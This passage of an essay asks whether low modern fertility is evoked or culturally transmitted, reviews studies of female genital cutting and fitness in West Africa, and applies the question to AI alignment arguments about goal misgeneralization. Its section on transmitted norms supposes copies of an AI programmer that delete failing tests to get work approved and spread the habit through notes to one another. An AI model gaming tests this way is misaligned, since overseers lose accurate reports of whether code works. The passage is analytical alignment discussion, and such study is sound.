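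A corrected analysis would still have trouble separating evoked from transmitted culture. Mathew and Perreault rightly argue that their method is cautious, because some of the effect of ecology comes from people learning customs that suit the local environment. But a condition that their six or seven ecological predictors miss, such as the timing of a salmon run, could evoke the same behavior in related or neighboring tribes. Their measures could then show an effect of cultural history that comes from neither social learning nor genetic evolution, which Mathew and Perreault say are its only possible sources.

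Towner and colleagues also think the study addresses the wrong question. They say that nobody seriously believes people invent their behavior afresh in each generation, and that social learning is itself a way of adapting to the environment. Mathew and Perreault reply that other animals do work out much of their behavior for themselves, and that some researchers, including Tooby and Cosmides, have stressed similar mechanisms in people. They add that tree-based methods, which some of their critics have promoted, already depend on being able to separate the effects of shared ancestry from other causes. These are reasonable grounds for studying the question, but they don't fix the problems with the analysis.

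Nobody appears to have published the complete reanalysis that Towner and colleagues called for. The closest later work uses data on modern countries. *How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology?* (2023) reports that, beyond what countries' closeness in space and culture could explain, current ecological conditions explained an average of 16 percent of cultural variation and long-run average conditions explained 20 percent. These shares of variation can't confirm or refute the 70 percent figure, which is the share of traits for which ecology had the larger effect. The study's correction for closeness, like other corrections for ancestry and location, may also understate ecology's role.

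### Why following ancestry is not the same as losing fitness

The share of variation in behavior that follows ancestry doesn't show how much behavior is maladaptive. Suppose the tribes in one language family smoke their salmon, those in another dry it, and both methods work equally well. Ancestry explains all the variation between the tribes, but nobody loses any fitness. If every tribe in both families instead had the same harmful food taboo, ancestry would explain none of the variation, because there wouldn't be any, yet everyone would have lower fitness.

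A custom's age is also a poor guide to whether it follows ecology or ancestry. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, compared societies in sub-Saharan Africa with those in island Southeast Asia and the Pacific. They found that traits linked more directly to the environment changed more slowly. Perhaps people who abandon a method that suits the place soon return to it. Two related tribes could keep such a method for thousands of years because it works, and a researcher using an analysis like Mathew and Perreault's might attribute the similarity to common ancestry.

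Directly comparing people who follow a custom with people who don't is a better guide, and two researchers have done this for a custom that causes obvious harm.

### Female genital cutting and its origins

Female genital cutting is the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for no medical reason. It causes severe pain and can lead to dangerous complications in childbirth. Two to three million families a year choose it for their daughters, according to *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour* (Howard and Gibson, 2017). The practice therefore looks like a good candidate for a norm that spreads even though it lowers fitness.

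*Origins of genital mutilation/cutting* (Gibson, 2022) describes a tree-based study by Šaffa and colleagues, who inferred that genital cutting probably arose separately several times in the past 5,000 to 7,000 years. They found that societies began cutting girls only after they were cutting boys.

In *The Origins and Maintenance of Female Genital Modification across Africa*, Ross, Strimling and colleagues (2016) built mathematical models of how cutting might begin and persist, then tested the models' predictions using Bayesian tree-based methods and data on African societies. The models predicted that cutting would tend to originate in societies divided into social ranks and that ranking would also favor its adoption, and the tests gave some support to both predictions. One possible reason is that families in such societies compete to marry their daughters to powerful men, who want to be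 sure that their wives' children are their own.

However, the review *Sex ratios and gender norms* reports that cutting may have only a limited effect on women's sexual behavior, and therefore on men's certainty about paternity.

Other researchers have proposed different causes of female genital cutting. *On the Economic Origins of Constraints on Women's Sexuality* (Becker, 2018) tested an explanation based on local conditions, that herding encouraged an especially invasive form of cutting because herders were often away from their wives for long periods. *Female Genital Cutting and the Slave Trade* (Corno, La Ferrara and Voena, 2021) tested one based on contact between peoples, that the practice was connected to the Red Sea slave trade. Neither explanation shows whether a mother who has her daughter cut today will have fewer grandchildren as a result.

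### Fitness in West Africa

Howard and Gibson addressed that question with household surveys from Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal. The surveys covered 47 ethnic groups, according to Inquirer's *Female genital cutting has 'evolutionary' drive*. Girls were more likely to have been cut if their mothers belonged to groups where cutting was common. Parents' choices therefore seem to depend partly on what the people around them do, which would make the difference between groups at least partly transmitted. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* notes how little evidence there is about whom parents learn from.

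Howard and Gibson then compared how many living children cut and uncut women had by the age of 40. Cut women had more where cutting was common, and uncut women had more where it was rare. Howard and Gibson suggest that women who follow their group's custom find it easier to marry and have more resources for raising children. They stress that they are not claiming any health benefit from cutting.

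A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a woman with no disadvantages raises five children. Being cut reduces that number by 0.2 through its effects on her health, whatever her neighbors do. Differing from other women in her group also reduces it by making it harder to marry well, and this reduction equals the share of women in the group who differ from her. If 90 percent of women are cut, worse marriage prospects mean that an uncut woman raises 0.9 fewer children and a cut woman 0.1 fewer.

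| Share of women in the group who are cut | Surviving children of a cut woman | Surviving children of an uncut woman |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 4.1 |

In the third group, parents who refuse to have their daughter cut can expect fewer grandchildren than parents who agree. But if the whole group gave up cutting, every woman would have five surviving children, more than any woman in the table has. The custom harms everyone, but following it is not maladaptive for any one family, because one family can't change what the others do. The calculation leaves out any suffering that doesn't affect how many children the girl goes on to raise.

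The same model gives a tipping point. If cutting costs *h* children through health and being the only unusual woman in the group costs *m*, cutting pays when the share of cut women is above

1/2 + *h*/(2*m*).

With *h* at 0.2 and *m* at 1, the tipping point is 60 percent. Nature Middle East (2017) reports that Howard and Gibson's results suggest cutting was already declining in groups where fewer than half of women were cut, and that they expect it to disappear slowly from any group that falls below that level. If the tipping point is close to half, the harm to health, measured in lost children, must be small compared with the penalty for being unusual. Greater harm would raise the tipping point, and families would have reason to abandon the custom sooner.

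Parents who follow the majority here may not be conforming blindly, because they might gain grandchildren by it. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* questions whether people adopt common or prestigious behavior with little concern for what they gain from it. The small families in Sweden are different, because whatever a couple gained by having a family of the usual size didn't make up for the children they didn't have.

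### Whether the West African result is reliable

Macfarlane (2017), in *Claims female genital mutilation can have evolutionary benefits are unproven*, objects that Howard and Gibson found only a correlation. Cut and uncut women might have had different access to maternity care or grown up with different levels of disease. The problem may be worst where one choice is rare. For example, an uncut woman in a group that cuts nearly all its girls may have had educated parents in a city, and city women with more schooling tend to have smaller families. She could then have fewer children even if she had no trouble finding a husband. Adjusting for schooling and residence would reduce this problem, but surveys rarely record all the ways such families differ from others.

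The surveys also left out women who had died in childbirth. Mali had 1,100 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 1990, and at that rate a woman who gave birth six times would have about a 6 percent chance of dying as a result. If cutting raised that risk by half, about three more cut women in every hundred would be missing from the survey. Their absence would make cutting look less harmful than it was, but could reverse the result only where cut women's advantage was small.

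Macfarlane points out that five countries are too few for the type of model Howard and Gibson used, since statisticians recommend at least 15. Having 47 ethnic groups helps, because the main comparison is between groups, but groups in the same country share clinics and laws. The campaign group Orchid Project adds that an ethnic group is only a rough stand-in for the people whose opinions a family considers. A family might care much more about opinions in its own village, or in the few villages where its daughters are likely to marry.

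Another difficulty is that cutting declined at different speeds in groups where it had been equally common. It was widespread among mothers in both Mali and Burkina Faso. The share of their daughters who had been cut was nearly as high in Mali but substantially lower in Burkina Faso. If parents were influenced only by what most women had experienced, the practice should have persisted in both countries. Something else was changing parents' decisions in Burkina Faso, and it may also have affected how many children survived.

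Howard and Gibson used one survey from each country, but most of these countries repeat their surveys every three to five years, so researchers could follow the same ethnic groups as cutting becomes less common. If the marriage explanation is right, uncut women's disadvantage should shrink as their numbers grow and turn into an advantage near the tipping point. If uncut women have fewer children only because they are more educated, the gap should depend on their schooling, even after most girls in the group are uncut.

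## What the answer implies for human misalignment as evidence about AI

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI cite small modern families as evidence that developers might train an AI system to do one thing and get a system that pursues another. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies, yet it produced people who stop at two children. How much these researchers can learn from the human case depends partly on whether low fertility is evoked or transmitted.

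### The argument from evolution

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a measure of performance and using gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to improve that measure. They don't write the system's goals by hand. In the comparison with evolution, genetic fitness corresponds to the developers' measure, and the human mind to the trained system.

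In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms "base optimizer", for a process that produces a system, and "mesa-optimizer", for a resulting system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Natural selection is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers, whose goals need not match what selection favored. Hubinger and colleagues gave the decision not to have children as a possible example of such a mismatch. In a footnote, they said they meant the comparison only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

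They also gave an example that involves no biology. Developers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and it scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks red things gets the same score as an agent that seeks doors, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have made. The difference appears only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. There, the first agent might walk skillfully to a red chair. Researchers now usually call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

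Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The book uses the comparison with evolution, and Soares illustrated it on the Clearer Thinking podcast with the example of food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but now that Oreos and Doritos exist, it leads people to eat badly. He thinks the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't carry over to the future either.

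One objection is that many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these people want a family, not copies of their genes. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate sperm or eggs, and sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecular machinery, preventing illness without changing the person's personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most parents would eventually be glad for their children to have it.

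Sperm donation is better evidence about motives than family size. A couple who stop at two might be trying to protect those children's prospects, but a sperm donor doesn't pay to raise the children. Few men try to donate as often as they can, which suggests that few men value genetic fitness for its own sake. That inference holds whatever caused small families, but the cause matters when researchers ask which part of AI development could go wrong in the same way.

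### If low fertility is evoked

If low fertility is evoked, motives that evolved long ago are operating in new conditions (the mismatch described earlier), and the case closely resembles the maze. On Kaplan's theory, for example, the income parents want for their children corresponds to the color red, and descendants correspond to the door. Parents still pursue that income even though it no longer leads to more descendants.

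An AI system could then go wrong without learning a bad goal from anyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog's critical review of the book. In his reply, he discusses what in an AI might correspond to the human desire for sex. He lists habits that accompany good behavior in training but would make bad ultimate goals, such as being polite, solving math problems and telling people what they want to hear.

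Developers could test a system in unfamiliar conditions to look for this kind of fault, and they could try to prevent it by training with doors of many colors. Bentham's Bulldog argued that this is an important difference from evolution, because developers can aim for good behavior in situations the system has not yet met. Harms agrees that this difference gives some hope, but he doubts that developers will have enough foresight. Selection never acted on our ancestors' responses to condoms, and developers can't easily prepare a system for technologies that nobody has invented. His example is a digital copy of a person that has altered itself to want only to make money as an accountant. A system might treat people well in every situation its developers thought of and still treat such a being badly.

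Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that the human case has this form. Developers train the maze agent first and then move it to a new maze, whereas a modern Swede has been learning in modern conditions since birth. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern people as different "training runs" and finds it unsurprising that they behave differently.

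The strength of this objection depends on when the cue acts. If a woman puts off having a child at 30 because she has just been offered a demanding job, most of her motives formed before her circumstances changed, and she is like the agent in a new maze. If she wants few children because hardly any children died where she grew up, she is more like an agent trained in different mazes from the start. An inherited rule may still be responsible in the second case, but the corresponding fault in AI would be in how a system forms its goals. Developers would need to train several systems in different conditions to find it.

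### If low fertility is transmitted

If low fertility is culturally transmitted, selection produced people who could learn what to want from others, and much of their departure from genetic fitness came from later learning to want small families. The closest AI equivalent is a system that acquires a goal from human writing, its users or other AI systems. Its original training made it able to learn the goal but did not supply it.

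Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of an AI programmer, which leave notes for one another. One copy writes that the quickest way to get work approved is to delete any test that the code fails. Other copies read the note, start deleting failed tests too, and write similar notes. The company could have tested one copy alone for weeks without seeing this habit.

The condition for the spread of a small-family norm also applies here. While the habit is rare, each round multiplies the share of copies that have it by about (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*), where *s* is the fraction of affected copies that the company finds and resets, and *h* is the number of other copies that each remaining one converts. If the company resets 20 percent of them and *h* is 0.5, the factor is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, and after 20 rounds the habit is about 38 times as common. If the company resets 40 percent, the factor is 0.9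 and the habit dies out.

AI developers can reset their systems, which nobody could do with people who had adopted a small-family norm. But developers might have much less time to act, because AI systems might read one another's notes within minutes, while a round of social learning among people can take years.

Other writers see human learning as a reason for optimism about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI training is more like a person's upbringing than like natural selection. They say that someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. They conclude, "You do get what you train for." On this view, if couples have few children because they grew up among people who admired small families, their upbringing had its expected effect.

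But births fell because many people did not keep the norm they grew up with. Flemish couples in 1880 had large families, and within a few generations their descendants had small ones. Christian Europe's condemnation of lending at interest also faded. Upbringing may predict people's values well while everyone around them agrees, but less well once they hear from outsiders. Developers who rely on this comparison therefore need to know what a system will learn after release, and from whom.

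### Whether the learning rule is mismatched

Selection also shaped people's learning biases, so transmitted low fertility may be a kind of mismatch too. Copying successful people once tended to raise fitness, but now it can mean copying a professional with one child. If transmitted low fertility is a mismatch, both explanations involve an evolved rule that fails in new conditions, and both resemble goal misgeneralization.

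This objection is right about where the habit of copying came from, but the two explanations still aren't equivalent. Suppose a second agent in the training mazes always goes to a door, and the first agent learns to follow it. In a new maze, the leader goes to a window and the follower goes there too. This fits the objection, since the follower's rule has failed in new conditions. But someone who studied only the follower couldn't have predicted that it would end up at the window.

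Learning biases that are similar everywhere can't by themselves explain why couples in Bruges had larger families than couples in Liège. In the earlier model, two villages with identical conditions and rules for learning could end up at opposite extremes just because they had different starting points. What people come to want, and how quickly they change, therefore also depends on whom they meet and what those people already believe. Similarly, developers who understood exactly how one AI system learned would still need to know what the systems around it were doing.

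The objection also assumes that the environment has changed. If Boyd and Richerson are right about credulity, people who learn from others will always pick up some maladaptive behavior, even in the conditions where that ability evolved. An AI system that learned from others might have the same weakness in conditions exactly like those of its training, so more varied training would not remove it.

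### Cultural accumulation

Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which AI systems suddenly become much more capable and the methods that constrained their goals stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, because human abilities grew enormously while human genes changed little.

Pope attributes this growth to culture, which lets humans pass on some of what they learn, whereas what other animals learn is lost when they die. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He estimates that if one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers can't get a similar jump, he argues, because they don't discard nearly everything a system learns over billions of steps.

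Pope's estimate is very rough, since he treats one update in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of selection. It also overstates the contrast with other animals, some of which pass on learned behavior, as when young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching older ones. But Pope is surely right that culture can change people much faster than genes can, and the transmitted account of low fertility relies on the same fact. People can learn from one another to want two children, just as they can learn skills such as building a kayak.

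Pope thinks AI progress could still speed up suddenly if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data. He compares both to human culture, because what one generation produces helps to train the next. He also expects current methods of shaping AI systems' behavior to mostly keep working through such a speedup. If low fertility is culturally transmitted, that expectation needs careful testing, because human culture changed what people wanted as well as what they could do.

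### What corresponds to culture in AI

These writers also disagree about which stage of AI development corresponds to human learning. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a system adapts to its input text without changing its parameters. Pope, like Barnett and colleagues, instead compares gradient descent to the learning a person does in a lifetime.

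| | Equivalent of natural selection | Equivalent of a person's learning | Where a transmitted norm would enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Gradient descent | In-context learning | Text and messages that the system reads while working |
| Pope; Barnett and colleagues | Choosing the system's design and how it learns | Gradient descent | Training data |

If low fertility is transmitted, Buckman's comparison suggests checking what AI systems read after their release, including messages from one another, while the other comparison suggests checking what developers put in the training data. Developers could check both without deciding which comparison is better.

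The relevance of the genome's size is also disputed. Barnett and colleagues argue that selection had only coarse control over human motives, because it acts on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter in an AI system, so developers should have much finer control over its behavior.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but do not find it reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. They suggest that selection produced some genuinely friendly people because, with so few genes, this was the simplest way to produce people who looked friendly. Gradient descent can store a huge number of friendly conversational patterns without producing real friendliness.

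Gradient descent may be too unlike natural selection to produce the friendliness that people have. If so, people's indifference to genetic fitness is also a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce, which weakens the argument from low fertility.

### Whether people have abandoned fitness

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, questions whether humans have departed from what natural selection favors. She uses "natural selection" broadly, to mean selection for anything that tends to exist and persist, including genes, ideas and tools. By that standard, humans may be doing remarkably well, since they have a chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other stars.

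However, biologists usually mean something narrower by genetic fitness. Natural selection changes the relative frequency of competing genes, and it can favor a gene that drives its population toward extinction. Humanity's survival is therefore a different measure from genetic fitness. That survival would also give AI developers little comfort, because a system that is very good at surviving may still not do what they want.

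Grace's broad definition fits the transmitted account fairly well. A small-family norm that spreads from person to person itself persists, and the people who spread it have high cultural fitness in Boyd and Richerson's sense. But by this standard, a celibate sect would also count as a success as long as it kept recruiting.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 post by the LessWrong user peralice, defends human alignment on narrower grounds. It argues that selection favors heritable traits, whatever molecules carry them, and that most people want there to be future people like themselves. On this view, parents who chose the DNA-replacing treatment would not be giving up genetic fitness if their children could still pass on the family's traits another way.

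That answers the thought experiment well, but not the Swedish evidence that most people had far fewer children than would have maximized their fitness. A commenter on peralice's post reasonably replied that humans produce babies at a rate well above chance but well below the optimum. Whether that counts as "aligned" depends partly on how the word is defined, but developers would probably not be satisfied with an AI system that pursued their goal that loosely.

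Some new technologies bring people's desires and their genetic fitness closer together, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect the two to grow further apart as technology improves. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* offers the artificial sweetener sucralose as a counterexample. Too much sugar can make people obese and less fertile, and sucralose lets them enjoy sweetness without this harm. In vitro fertilization is a more direct example, since it gives children to people who want them and could not otherwise conceive.

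### Which conclusions depend on the verdict

Both explanations of low fertility support the modest claim that selecting for one thing can produce minds that pursue another. Even peralice accepts this. The lesson of the red doors, that we can't tell from a good training score which of several possible goals produced it, also holds under both explanations because it doesn't depend on facts about humans.

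Neither explanation shows how likely an AI system is to end up with unintended goals. Billions of people have small families, but they all belong to one species and share an evolved psychology, so they are not independent cases. They are closer to one data point than to billions for estimating how often a selection process produces minds with goals that differ from what it selected for. Cross-cultural researchers face the same difficulty, called Galton's problem, when they compare related societies.

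Peralice argues that broad comparisons with evolution now matter little anyway, because researchers can study AI systems directly. Someone who wants to know how many people have died in a current war should look at reports from that war, not the average for past wars. This is a strong argument against using birth rates to predict how AI systems will behave. But researchers can still get ideas for tests from the human case, and the best tests depend on what caused low fertility.

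| Question about AI | If low fertility is mostly evoked | If low fertility is mostly transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Where might an unintended goal come from? | Motives, or rules for forming them, that training produced | Data or other agents that the system learns from |
| Could one system go wrong by itself? | Yes, when conditions change | Perhaps, but low fertility would be little evidence of it |
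| What test might reveal the problem? | Putting one system in unfamiliar conditions | Letting many systems interact for a long time |
| What would determine how fast it appeared? | How quickly conditions changed, and when the system responded to them | How often systems learned from one another, and which ones had most influence |
| What might help to prevent it? | More varied training | Controlling what systems learn from, and resetting affected copies |

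If low fertility has both causes, developers would need both kinds of test. A new situation might change the behavior of a few copies of an AI system, and the rest might then pick up the new behavior from them, as the farmers in the invented factory town learned from the clerks. Developers who tested copies one at a time might find a rare fault and underestimate how common it would become.
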